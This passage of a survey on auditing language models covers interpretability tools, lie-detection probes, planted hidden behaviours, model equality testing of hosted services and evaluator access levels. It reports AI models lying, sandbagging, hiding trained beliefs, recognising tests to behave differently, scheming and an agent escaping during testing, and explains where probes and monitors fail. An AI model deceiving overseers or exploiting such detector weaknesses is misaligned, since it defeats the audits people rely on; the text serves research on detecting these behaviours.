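The researchers turned these experiments into prediction questions. A language model reads the original conversation and a description of an edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

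In some trials, the predictor could also make up to five calls to an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA. In each SAE call, it could choose up to 32 tokens and see the 15 strongest features at each, with their labels. For Gemma, the researchers used dictionaries from Google's Gemma Scope 2. The table gives AUROC scores on 1,294 questions about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
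|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more calls or tokens made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

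The tools did influence the predictors' answers. Each tool changed 8 to 16 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, but introduced about as many mistakes as it corrected. The NLA made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that did.

In one question, the user made a request about the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would not affect Gemma's choice. Without the NLA, Claude had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

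The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour. But they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of the 479 effective edits that the researchers checked.

Planted behaviour can be easier to detect than the effect of a misleading prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. When an ordinary prompt misleads a model, the cause is already in the text, so the auditor learns little from a tool that lists the text's concepts.

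CHIVE found and explained thousands of behaviours using only prompts and replies, without access to the model's internals. Each investigation for the evaluation data cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the target model. An auditor who can run a model could use the same method without training a dictionary.

### Were the tests fair to dictionaries?

One objection to auditing games is that planted behaviours may be unusually visible inside a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of altered models with those of the originals on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The differences often revealed what the altered model had been trained on. When they amplified the difference in a model trained to give risky financial advice, it answered a request for a joke by promoting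 high-growth stocks. An agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model.

Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed these traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues got mixed results in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained 61 small models with planted behaviours, adjusting the training so that models with the same behaviour displayed it about equally often. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder for activation oracles to identify in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

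How the model acquired the behaviour mattered more. Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the altered models' replies. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained on it directly. Both groups displayed the behaviour at similar rates, so the difference was not simply that the new models had learned it less well.

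They also tried a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary on 12 altered models. The share of relevant features exceeded the level expected from noise in only one of them, and only barely (6.2 per cent compared with 5.7). This was a limited test, with one dictionary of 16,384 features at one layer of a one-billion-parameter model.

If planted behaviours are easier to detect than natural ones, the poor results for dictionaries in AuditBench are even more discouraging. But AuditBench also put dictionaries at a disadvantage, because Goodfire trained its dictionary on the original Llama model, and that dictionary might have no feature for something the model learned later. CHIVE avoids this problem because it studies behaviour that the models already had, and dictionaries did not help there either.

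The SAE tool in AuditBench was also limited to 50 generic prompts that the agent could not change. This is a serious limitation for behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally, and none of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. Assisted user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with SFT, because the target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

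An auditor could run a dictionary on any text, not just the 50 prompts used in AuditBench, so the benchmark probably underestimates what SAEs can do. However, the activation oracles used the same prompts and still did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, so the choice of prompts can't fully explain why SAEs did worse.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, may have been another limitation, since it was not a very strong model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents might make better use of the tools, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from SAEs in CHIVE.

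Neither study tested steering with dictionary features. AuditBench took its steering directions from pairs of contrasting texts, and CHIVE prohibited changes to the model because making them would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. An outsider with the weights can strengthen or suppress any feature, as researchers did with the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B. How much this would help an auditor in a game is unknown.

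### Finding leads and testing them

CHIVE gives the predictor both the behaviour and a possible cause, while an auditor looking for unknown problems starts with neither. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. The same argument applies to dictionaries, because a misleading feature label does less harm if the auditor treats it as a reason to investigate than if they report it as proof.

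An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data. An outsider could have suspected the same thing but could not have confirmed it this way without the training data.

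Karvonen and colleagues, the CHIVE researchers, doubt that generating hypotheses is the hard part. They took four cases in which an NLA had suggested an explanation, including the Russian replies, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In each case, both models included the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For the Russian replies, the reported cause was Claude Opus 4.1's first guess in 9 of 10 attempts. If a language model can list a few plausible causes, deciding which is correct is the harder task, and the internal tools did not help with that.

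However, the older models were explaining behaviour that somebody had already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that internal tools could be useful for scanning many transcripts or suggesting what hidden behaviour a fine-tuned model might have. Dictionaries are better suited than NLAs to large-scale scanning because they need little computation per token. Neither AuditBench nor CHIVE tested this use.

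Prompting can also fail to find a behaviour. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the models in a 2025 auditing game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. An auditor who has tried prompting without success therefore has some reason to try a dictionary, then test any lead by changing the prompts and observing the replies. The agent that found the bias against AI regulation worked in much the same way, using the features to pick a subject and then ordinary questions to reveal the behaviour.

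## Is internal access worth more than extra queries or compute?

AuditBench mostly held the auditor's budget fixed and varied the tools. But auditors also have to decide whether to ask for deeper access to the model, more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far each can replace the others.

### Curves of equal quality

The method starts with an audit question whose answer the researchers already know. They train a probe to answer it from the information an auditor would have, varying access (how much of the model the probe can read), data (the number of queries) and compute (the number of parameters in the probe). They record the best score for each combination, then draw curves through the combinations that score the same.

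Suppose an auditor with 100 queries and access to one hidden layer scores 0.90, and another with 1,000 queries and no access to hidden layers also scores 0.90. In this case, 900 extra queries can replace access to the layer. If an auditor without that access could not reach 0.90 with any number of queries, extra queries could not replace it.

In its simplest form, a probe is a single formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

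Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the activation has some property, such as coming from a lie. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples labelled as lies and low for the rest. If w = (1, −0.5), b = 0 and h = (3, 4), then w · h is 1 and p is 0.73.

Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as probes so they could vary the probes' size. The simple formula detected lies about as well as the best network.

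### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A model that approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another has a gap of 0.2. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's response to each.

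More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. It makes sense that access helped least, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs and the main difficulty is estimating two averages precisely. With 50 queries per group and the approval rates above, a direct estimate of the gap has a standard error of √(0.24/50 + 0.24/50), or about 0.10. Using 200 queries per group halves the standard error.

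In the second task, a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might hide a rejection by reporting the decision for a similar applicant whom the model approved. For each query to 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers chose a substitute input with similar characteristics for which the model made the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

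When the probe used only the model's predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement, and larger probes rarely helped.

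The value of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone detected them almost perfectly. An auditor who has the weights can avoid the problem by running the query on their own copy and comparing the answers.

### Lies by four open-weight models

The third task used four large language models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true, and the system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model follows an instruction to deceive and gives the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

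The table shows the AUROC of the largest probes, averaged across the four models. Each row adds to the information in the row above.

| What the probe could read | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five earlier layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Auditors with access to one hidden layer got better results from 100 transcripts than auditors without that access got from 3,000. The best audits needed both access to the layer and a large number of transcripts. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035.

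Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, 97 per cent of the way through the network. If this holds for other models, the developer of a closed model could support this kind of audit by sharing activations from one layer. But the probes always received that layer before any earlier one, so a middle layer might have done just as well by itself.

The results also differed by model. With 3,000 transcripts, the reply text alone scored 0.80 for Mistral and 0.93 for Gemma. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored higher (0.88) than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.85), so more data could make up for less access. A rule about auditors' access based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

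Running about 20,800 transcripts through the four models to record their activations took 2.4 A100-hours, or about $5 at the November median price. Labels are harder to get, because someone has to establish what each model answers when nothing induces it to lie.

### Detecting lies or detecting instructions?

These results may exaggerate the value of internal access. The text-only probe used only compressed counts of word fragments, so it had little chance of detecting lies that depend on facts such as Bishkek being a city. An auditor without internal access could ask a strong language model to check the facts, which would probably catch most of these lies. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

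The researchers also included the system prompt when they recorded the activations. The probe had no direct access to the prompt, but the activations may have contained traces of the instruction to deceive. A probe could then score well by detecting that the model had been told to lie.

Earlier lie detectors have made similar mistakes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets. They tested the detectors on correct answers in the wrong format, such as "(13)", and wrong answers in the required format, such as "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes scored below chance, apparently because they tracked whether an answer followed the instruction rather than whether it was true.

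In another test, the models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. One probe scored 0.90 when true and false replies had different system prompts, but only 0.33 when they had the same system prompt.

Better training examples largely fixed these problems. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the system prompt required a wrong answer. They paired that prompt with both right and wrong answers and labelled each answer by its correctness, so obedience to the prompt no longer predicted the label. The new probe scored 0.98 on the same-prompt test for Llama and at least 0.90 on all three models tested. An auditor should include similar examples when training a probe, though other misleading patterns may remain.

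### Lies the probe had not seen

Goyal and colleagues also tested their probes on three new kinds of lie. In one, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, it deliberately chooses the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about weapons or cyberattacks. In the third, it claims the opposite of a personality trait it normally describes itself as having.

With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. Llama's probe scored 0.81 on personality claims, where the system prompt could again tell the model to lie, but only 0.49 on deliberately wrong options. *Rift* found perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model, but all those lies used the same format.

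More resources did not reliably help probes detect new kinds of lie. For probes that could read hidden layers, increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score by 0.015 to 0.028. On deliberately wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral did better with word probabilities alone than with hidden layers added. The extra information may have helped the probes learn details specific to the original kind of lie. Larger probes scored 0.03 higher on average.

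Incorrect labels may explain some of the decline. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report label noise in what appears to be the same data on dangerous questions. But they also found a similar weakness in their own tests at the UK's AI Security Institute.

One study trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the belief. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of lies and the percentage of honest replies classified correctly. For two activation probes and a detector based on word probabilities, the median fell from 81–85 per cent on prompted lies to 50–65 per cent on lies the models had been trained to tell.

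A language model that read the transcripts, including the reasoning, reached 82 per cent on the trained lies. The comparison favoured this model because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Still, when the reasoning is available, reading it is a sensible first step.

All four methods tended to work better on prompted lies from more capable models, in tests on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. This trend may not hold for trained lies, which Cooney and colleagues tested on only two closely related models.

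An auditor also has to choose the score above which a reply counts as a lie. One of the activation probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it still tended to rank them above honest replies. But its balanced accuracy was only 52 per cent, because a threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer worked. Goyal and colleagues used AUROC, which does not reveal this problem.

False alarms are another difficulty when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 90 per cent of lies but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies. In a million replies, it would catch 90 lies and flag about 10,000 honest replies. The auditor would need another way to check the flagged replies.

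### What the resource curves leave out

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and 865 parameters each, and many of the probes that audited them were far larger. The probes were also trained on more than 1,000 other classifiers with known answers, and the query counts do not include this training. Few auditors would have a comparable set of classifiers. "Compute" referred only to the probe's size, although running the model can be the main use of compute when auditing a large model.

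The curves also partly reflect luck, because the researchers trained 64 probes for each combination of resources and plotted the best score on the test set. For Mistral with reply text alone and a smaller probe, the average score was 0.78 and the best was 0.81. The scores in the table above are averages, so they avoid this problem.

The study tested only probes, so it provides no direct evidence about dictionaries or about experiments that require the weights, such as steering and fine-tuning.

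### Choosing between a probe and a dictionary

A dictionary can reveal unexpected faults, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known fault. For known concepts, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on the original activations with probes on dictionary features in 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. It simulated a researcher who chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, which avoids choosing on the test set. The researcher first chose from five ordinary methods, then from the same five plus probes on dictionary features.

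Adding the dictionary probes slightly lowered the average score under normal conditions and did not help when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In separate comparisons, dictionary probes did worse on average when labels were incorrect and when the test text differed from the training text.

A probe may need only a few examples of the fault if the auditor has plenty of normal ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with one to ten examples of spam or dishonesty. Using hundreds of normal examples, instead of only as many as there were of spam or dishonesty, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average.

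For spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse. They caution that spam is an easy concept for modern models, so subtle misbehaviour may require more examples.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the example of finding out what makes people click on a headline, which suits a dictionary better than a probe. A probe can test for surprise or anger, but someone has to suggest those concepts first. A dictionary provides a list of candidate concepts to compare with the clicks.

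This is a good reason to prefer dictionaries to probes for open-ended searches, but auditors can also search by prompting, which worked better in AuditBench. The table lists a reasonable starting point for each kind of question.

| Audit question | Cheapest adequate method |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Compare average outputs over many queries |
| Did the provider return this model's real answer? | Run the query on downloaded weights; for a closed model, request hidden layers |
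| Does a known fault occur in a large set of replies? | Train a linear probe on labelled examples, then check what it flags |
| Did part of a prompt cause a behaviour? | Change that part and count how often the behaviour occurs |
| Is there a fault nobody has named? | Try varied prompts, then search a ready-made dictionary |
| Is the model hiding a goal it learned in training? | No single method is adequate; combine prompting, its written reasoning and internal tools |

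An auditor can also use a dictionary to find a fault and a probe to monitor for it. If a feature suggests that a model refuses harmless requests, the auditor can write prompts to test this and label the replies. The auditor can then train a probe on those examples and use it to search a much larger collection for the same fault, without the dictionary.

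## Does inspecting published weights tell us about the systems people use?

The methods described so far examine a copy of a model that the auditor runs. Most people use a copy that a company runs for them, often because they cannot afford the hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that this arrangement takes the model out of its publisher's control. A finding about published weights applies to such a service only if the service uses those weights and adds nothing that changes the result.

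Many companies may host the same open model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts on one platform in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Services with the same model name differed in speed, how they reported errors, and context length (the amount of text the model can take into account). Li and colleagues work for the company that runs the platform. The company routes requests between hosts, so it benefits if the choice of host matters. The researchers did not test whether the hosts ran identical weights.

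### From the file to the service

Take Jiralerspong and Bricken's finding that one feature of GPT-OSS-20B controls its refusal to write out song lyrics. On a hosted service, the finding could stop holding at any of these points:

- Compression. Hosts often store weights in fewer bits to save memory, which is known as quantisation. The rounding shifts the activations slightly, so a feature close to its threshold may switch on or off.
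- Fine-tuning. A host or its customer may train the model further and weaken the refusal, deliberately or not.
- Hidden instructions. A system prompt can forbid all quotation, or tell the model to supply whatever the user wants.
- Filters. A separate program may block lyrics after the model has written them, so that users see a refusal the model did not make.
- Tools. The bare model mostly invented the lyrics. With web search, it could copy real ones.
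- Routing. The service may send some requests to a different model, and the finding says nothing about those.

Hosts can also save money in ways that users are unlikely to notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists skipping layers, activating fewer experts, shortening the conversation history and reusing answers to similar earlier requests.

Hidden instructions alone can cause serious trouble. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that the version of Grok on the social network X received an altered system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Inspecting Grok's weights would not have revealed these changes.

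Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field and longer context among the changes that call for retesting. Longer context also affects the feature dictionaries used to interpret models. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope dictionaries on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. On documents of about 8,000 tokens, the reconstruction error near the end was 12 per cent higher than on the training text, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The loss is small, but agents often work with far longer texts.

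Findings about a model's knowledge should be more likely to hold after these changes than findings about its default behavior. A system prompt or filter can hide dangerous knowledge without removing it from the weights.

### Comparing the service with the file

An outsider with the weights can generate replies locally and compare them with the host's, but checking for identical replies does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts with random sampling switched off, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies. Differences in hardware and software are enough to change a word, and every later word depends on it.

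Model equality testing compares the two sets of replies statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between them as

distance = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the auditor's copy, y and y′ are replies from the host, k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, and E is an average. Suppose the auditor's copy answers a prompt with "the cat" half the time and "a dog" half the time, while the host always answers "the cat". On average, two replies from the auditor's copy agree at one position, two from the host agree at two, and one from each agree at one. The distance is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. If the host behaved like the auditor's copy, all three averages would be one and the distance would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

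The distance between two real samples is almost never exactly zero, even when they come from the same source. The auditor can pool the two sets, split them at random and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original distance is larger than 95 per cent of the recalculated ones, the auditor rejects the claim that the two sources are the same.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written.) It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected the substitution of a different model, except between some Llama models, where the rate fell to about 75 per cent.

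They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one of four Llama models hosted by one of nine companies. Eleven produced text that differed from the output of Meta's weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and on one task its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, as the paper discloses. The paper also states that no host saw the results before publication.

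The test is less reliable against a host that is trying to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a quantised 70-billion-parameter Llama model with genuine ones. When a fifth of the replies came from the quantised model, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. On smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20 per cent of the time even when every reply came from the quantised version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection of mixed replies, using a test that checks how the host's replies rank by likelihood among the local model's own.

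Both tests also reject honest hosts that add a system prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five small open models, changing only the system prompt. They compared the two tests with one of their own, which offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendars, and records which it picks. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly rejected.

| Test | Blank prompt | Short prompt | Long prompt |
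|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank-based test | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Tool choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The blank prompt was a single space. Changes of this kind are common. Wang and colleagues checked the token counts that 75 endpoints reported for a known message and found that 44 per cent of the endpoints deviated from the model's official template.

A test based on tool choice distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, using 1,000 queries per endpoint at a cost of less than a dollar. But a host can pass the test by using the real model for about half of its requests. The test also tolerates hidden prompts, which is a drawback for anyone studying the whole service. A user whose assistant has secret instructions is using a different system from the one the auditor inspected, even if the weights are identical. An auditor therefore needs one test for the weights and another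 for the complete service.

Services also change after an audit. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. In laboratory tests, this method detected a single step of fine-tuning. Across the 189 endpoints, it flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Most of the changes would be expected to involve such models, because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host them. The method cannot show whether the weights, the prompt or the hardware changed. It also requires token probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace returned.

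### Hashes and sealed hardware

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. Two auditors can compare hashes to confirm that they inspected the same weights, but a hash on a website does not show which file a host has loaded.

Hardware attestation can link the published weights to the model a host runs. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the host's staff cannot alter unnoticed. The chip hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the results with a key from its manufacturer. A user can compare the signed hash of the weights with the hash of the public file. If the host has compressed the weights, the hashes will differ, so the host would also have to publish the compressed file or a way to reproduce it.

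Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed environment reduced output by only 3 per cent, measured in tokens per second. But hosts must agree to offer attestation, and the software they load must be open to inspection. Song adds that users must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The measurement also does not cover filters and routers outside the sealed environment.

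*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check individual answers. The provider records the activations, and their hashes, at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The client then recalculates a chosen block inside sealed hardware and compares the results.

Song's system needs no special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. Each reply can then come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the computation followed the commitment while keeping the committed details secret. To save time, the proof covers only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even at the default,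 one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, so the method is far from practical for every reply from a large model. A proof also shows only that a hidden prompt has stayed the same, not that it is harmless.

*Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) proposes that developers of closed models publish a hash for every deployed version, record safety tests inside sealed hardware, and deposit the weights for later release. Outsiders could eventually confirm that the tested model was the one in use. With open weights, outsiders can already repeat the tests, and attestation by the host would show that it is running the model they tested.

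### Does a dictionary survive fine-tuning?

Many public dictionaries are trained on base models, while most people use chat models. To test whether this matters for Llama 3.1 8B, He et al. ran about 4,000 chat histories through Meta's chat version and rebuilt its activations with dictionaries trained on the base version. At every layer except the last, the dictionaries worked about as well as they had on the base model. With one middle-layer dictionary, the reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. He et al. caution that this does not mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, since predicting chat text may depend less on small errors.

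For Gemma 3's chat models, McDougall and colleagues trained the base models' dictionaries further instead of reusing them unchanged. They cite earlier Google DeepMind work suggesting that only a small fraction of features usually needs replacing. Starting from the base dictionaries also makes it easier to compare the base and chat models' features. Gemma Scope 2 gives no figures for how well the unchanged dictionaries would have worked, so it does not show how necessary the extra training was.

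Both results concern ordinary conversation. A dictionary can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well on average and still lack a feature for what fine-tuning added. In the first auditing game, for example, agents failed when they used a dictionary that had not been trained on the invented documents.

An auditor should therefore begin by measuring the old dictionary's error, L0 and effect on predictions, using replies from the new model. If these are close to the original figures, the dictionary is good enough for studying concepts that the base model already had. The auditor needs to retrain it if the figures are clearly worse, if the audit requires the last layer, or if the aim is to find out what the fine-tuning changed. Starting from the old dictionary is usually the cheapest way to retrain.

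### What open models show about closed ones

Most people use closed models, so researchers would like findings about open models to apply to closed ones too. There is reason to expect that some will, because leading language models are mostly transformers trained to predict similar kinds of text, and they all have to fit many concepts into limited space. He and colleagues cite work suggesting that models with different architectures share features, and that dictionary features show this better than neurons do. Dictionaries for Claude, GPT-4, Llama and Gemma have all produced features that people can name.

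But two models can share a concept without behaving the same way. A closed model probably represents copyright, as GPT-OSS does, though it may not refuse for the same reason or through a single feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken found political features in Qwen that had almost no effect when they transferred them to Llama, a model of similar size.

The similarity of two models' outputs seems to depend more on training than on size. Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the outputs of 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI, and found that models from the same family were usually more alike than models of the same size. An open model from the same developer may therefore be the best available substitute for a closed one, but the match can still be poor, since the outputs of some GPT generations differed widely. These comparisons also measured text, which is only indirect evidence about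 internal features.

Training for reasoning or agentic work can make even closely related models differ. In Wang and colleagues' tests of tool choice, a Qwen3 model trained to reason at length differed from the other Qwen3 models about 14 times as much as they differed from one another. Developers of closed agents have usually done their own training of this kind, with tools and tasks they have not published. The public dictionaries that cover every layer are available only for models with up to 35 billion parameters, so they offer little evidence about features that might appear only in much larger models.

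Another difficulty is that some models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that such a model could behave well during an evaluation and differently when people use it. Researchers who find a direction for test recognition in an open model can try the same method on a closed one only if they have access to its activations. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should have this access.

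Open models are therefore most useful for developing methods and suggesting hypotheses. If a feature makes an open model refuse harmless requests, an auditor can test whether a closed model refuses them too. If it does, its refusals may still have a different cause.

### Inspection after the fact

Developers publish weights after training, and often after using the model internally. Outsiders who rely on published weights cannot examine harm that happens earlier, such as theft of the weights or an agent escaping during testing, as OpenAI's did. Problems discovered after release are also harder to act on, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded the way a host can withdraw a service.

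AISI describes evaluators testing models at intervals throughout their development and use, including when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks. Apollo Research proposes that independent reviewers examine training runs for signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. The reviewers would see sensitive material but publish only their conclusions. Apollo Research accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that a specialist group could apply what it learns at one company to the others. These reviews would have to happen before the weights are published, so reviewers would need access that public weights cannot provide.

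## What access to model internals do laws and proposals give outsiders?

Outsiders can examine a closed model, or an open one before the developer publishes its weights, only if the developer permits it or a law compels the developer to cooperate. Until recently, companies mostly limited external evaluators to sending prompts and reading the replies.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model and see its outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also use the model's internals to design attacks, interpret its activations, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information about the model, such as its documentation and training data. They think audits meant to provide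 more scrutiny need more access.

Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with poor access may miss a dangerous capability, or overestimate one because they had no time to repeat a test.

Later experiments support only part of this argument. In AuditBench, tools that read activations helped less than prompting techniques, although the prompting techniques may also need more access than an ordinary customer gets. Activations were more useful for detecting familiar kinds of lies.

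Companies object that deeper access puts their trade secrets at risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with access to activations and gradients has a better chance of reconstructing parts of the model, possibly including its weights. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Privacy matters most when an audit covers training data or users' conversations.

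Most of these risks can be reduced without going back to black-box access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. For example, an auditor could send code for training a dictionary to the company's servers and get back only the finished dictionary. The auditor would have to trust that the servers had run the right model.

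Charnock and colleagues also suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, secure rooms for reading documents, and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation. They think existing safeguards can probably keep the risks manageable. Publishing a model's weights removes the risk that someone will steal them, but the developer may still want to protect its training data, safety filters and unreleased models.

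### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each includes everything in the level before it.

- AL1 is black-box access with basic information. Evaluators can query the model, read its written reasoning and switch off its filters. They also get training checkpoints, a version without refusals, the system prompt, and an outline of what the training data covered. This level could suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
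- AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, control over how the model picks each token, and the probabilities of those tokens. Evaluators also see how the safety filters respond and how the developer ran its own tests. This level could suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with any training objective. Evaluators also get a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full test reports. This level could suit a model whose release depends on the results.

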